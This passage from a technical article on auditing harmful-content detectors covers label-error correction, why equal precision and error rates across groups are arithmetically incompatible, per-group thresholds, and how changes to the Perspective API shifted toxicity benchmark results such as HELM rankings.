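The laboratory would report that its model is about 60% more hostile to group B, and testing more outputs would only make the laboratory more confident in that result. The Rogan–Gladen formula removes the gap if the laboratory uses each group's own error rates, but widens it from 3.8 points to 4.4 if the laboratory uses the average of the two false-positive rates.

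Correcting each group separately takes a lot of labels. The table below assumes the same error rates and a very large number of judged outputs. For Rogan–Gladen, 100 of each group's labels are for hostile outputs and the rest are for harmless ones. The other methods use random samples.

| Method | 95% margin on the gap, with 600 labels per group | Labels per group for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
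| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.7 points | 4,900 |
| Human labels alone | ±2.5 points | 3,600 |
| PPI++ | ±1.8 points | 1,900 |

With 600 labels per group, none of these methods could reliably detect a true gap of one point. Even with PPI++, a study of ten groups would need about 19,000 labels for a margin of one point, so it may be wiser to choose a few comparisons in advance.

### Why precision and error rates can't all be equal

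So far, both groups have had the same prevalence. When prevalence differs, a detector can't in general have the same precision, sensitivity and false-positive rate for both. The reason is simple arithmetic. Among flagged items, the ratio of false alarms to correct flags is

(1 − precision) / precision = ((1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate) / (prevalence × sensitivity)

Solving for the false-positive rate gives

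false-positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity, the group with the higher prevalence must have the higher false-positive rate. Take two forums with 10,000 messages each:

| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 500 (5%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Harmful messages flagged | 450 | 1,800 |
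| Harmless messages flagged | 150 | 600 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 1.6% | 7.5% |

A flag is equally reliable on both forums, but a harmless message on forum B is almost five times as likely to be flagged as one on forum A. If the detector had forum A's false-positive rate on both, its precision on forum B would be 93%, and flags would be less reliable on forum A than on forum B. Only a detector that raises no false alarms or catches nothing avoids this trade-off.

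Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) derived this identity for COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so at any threshold where the score was equally precise for both groups, its error rates had to differ between them. In a related result, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that, apart from special cases, a score can't be calibrated within each group and also give both groups the same average score among positives and the same average among negatives.

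The identity is sometimes a poor excuse for unequal error rates. If annotators label harmless posts in one dialect as offensive, they inflate the apparent prevalence of offensive posts in that dialect, and unequal error rates then look mathematically necessary. Anyone relying on the identity has to check first that the difference in prevalence is real.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Giving each group its own threshold can often make error rates more equal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a simulated case in which 50% of group A and 30% of group B are positive, and the score is calibrated for both groups. The precision in the last column can be calculated from the other figures.

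| | Group A, threshold 0.5 | Group B, threshold 0.5 | Group B, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| Miss rate | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| Precision | 73.1% | 68.5% | about 54% |

Lowering group B's threshold almost equalises both error rates between the groups. Whether this is an improvement depends on what a flag does. If flags protect group B's members from abuse, they get about as much protection as group A. If flags instead block group B's own posts, the lower threshold blocks nearly three times as many of their harmless posts without benefiting anyone in group A.

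The case for separate thresholds is strongest when the same score means different things for different groups. Sabadin and colleagues found that one toxicity classifier's typical score for harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the hateful sentences in French and 25% in Portuguese. A company could set each language's threshold using harmless text in that language. This would even out the errors, but the classifier would still distinguish hateful sentences from harmless ones little better than chance in both languages.

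If scores are calibrated for each group and each type of error does equal harm in every group, the cost formula gives every group the same threshold. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that a gap in false-positive rates is then a poor sign of unfairness, because the rate depends on how risk is spread within each group. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 60 of one group's 1,000 harmless messages, and the group then sends another 1,000 messages about recipes, none of which it flags. The false-positive rate falls from 6% to 3%, but the 60 messages are still wrongly flagged. The paper also notes that a less accurate detector can have a lower false-positive rate for a group, so equal rates may come from worse predictions.

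Setting a separate threshold for each group also raises practical problems. A program can identify a language fairly reliably, but guessing someone's race from their dialect is error-prone and intrusive, and treating people differently by race may be illegal. Attackers could switch to the language with the most lenient threshold. Each threshold also needs its own clean set. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes how to search many overlapping groups, such as combinations of race, sex and age, for high false-positive rates while limiting the share of flagged groups that are flagged by mistake.

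Separate thresholds for each language seem worthwhile whenever clean sets exist. For dialects, fixing the labels and retraining the detector is usually better, since a threshold can't correct the errors of annotators who misread the text. In either case, a company should check misses as well as false alarms. Raising the threshold for a dialect to reduce false alarms for its speakers also lets through more of the abuse written in it.

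### Scores from a service that changes

Comparisons between groups or models also require a detector that stays the same throughout, but Perspective has changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings that researchers use to provoke toxic output. Perspective had rated 21,744 of the texts as toxic in 2020 but rated only 11,676 as toxic in February 2023, a fall of 46% (the paper says 49%).

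The change affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models. HELM scored each model's output when it added the model, so older models had scores from an older version of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, the main toxicity measure changed for 13 models and 24 models changed rank, though the least toxic models barely moved. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place as its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, although the outputs themselves were the same.

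Methods for making models less toxic had the same problem. One method's published score for its worst outputs was 33.2%, and a few months later the same outputs scored 23.6%. A newer method could look better than an older one because its developers had run Perspective later. The researchers recommend rescoring old outputs before any comparison. For benchmarks such as HELM, they suggest keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model is added. If those scores have changed, every earlier model needs rescoring.

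Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, after which it can't be used for rescoring. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw never let users choose a fixed version and never published a full record of changes. Hartmann's team has archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a reference, but the archive can't be used to score new texts.

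OpenAI's free moderation service is an obvious replacement, but its versioning is only partly better. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) names a dated version of the model and gives its performance for each type of harm, but not for each demographic group or language. The examples in OpenAI's developer guide request "omni-moderation-latest" instead. OpenAI warns there that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so rules based on the model's scores may need recalibration.

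Guard models with downloadable weights, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are safer for research because anyone can keep a copy and run it again years later. But the weights alone aren't enough to reproduce a score, because these models take their definition of harm from a written policy in the prompt, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that people rarely track versions of those prompts carefully. Researchers therefore need to publish the exact model, prompt and threshold with each score.
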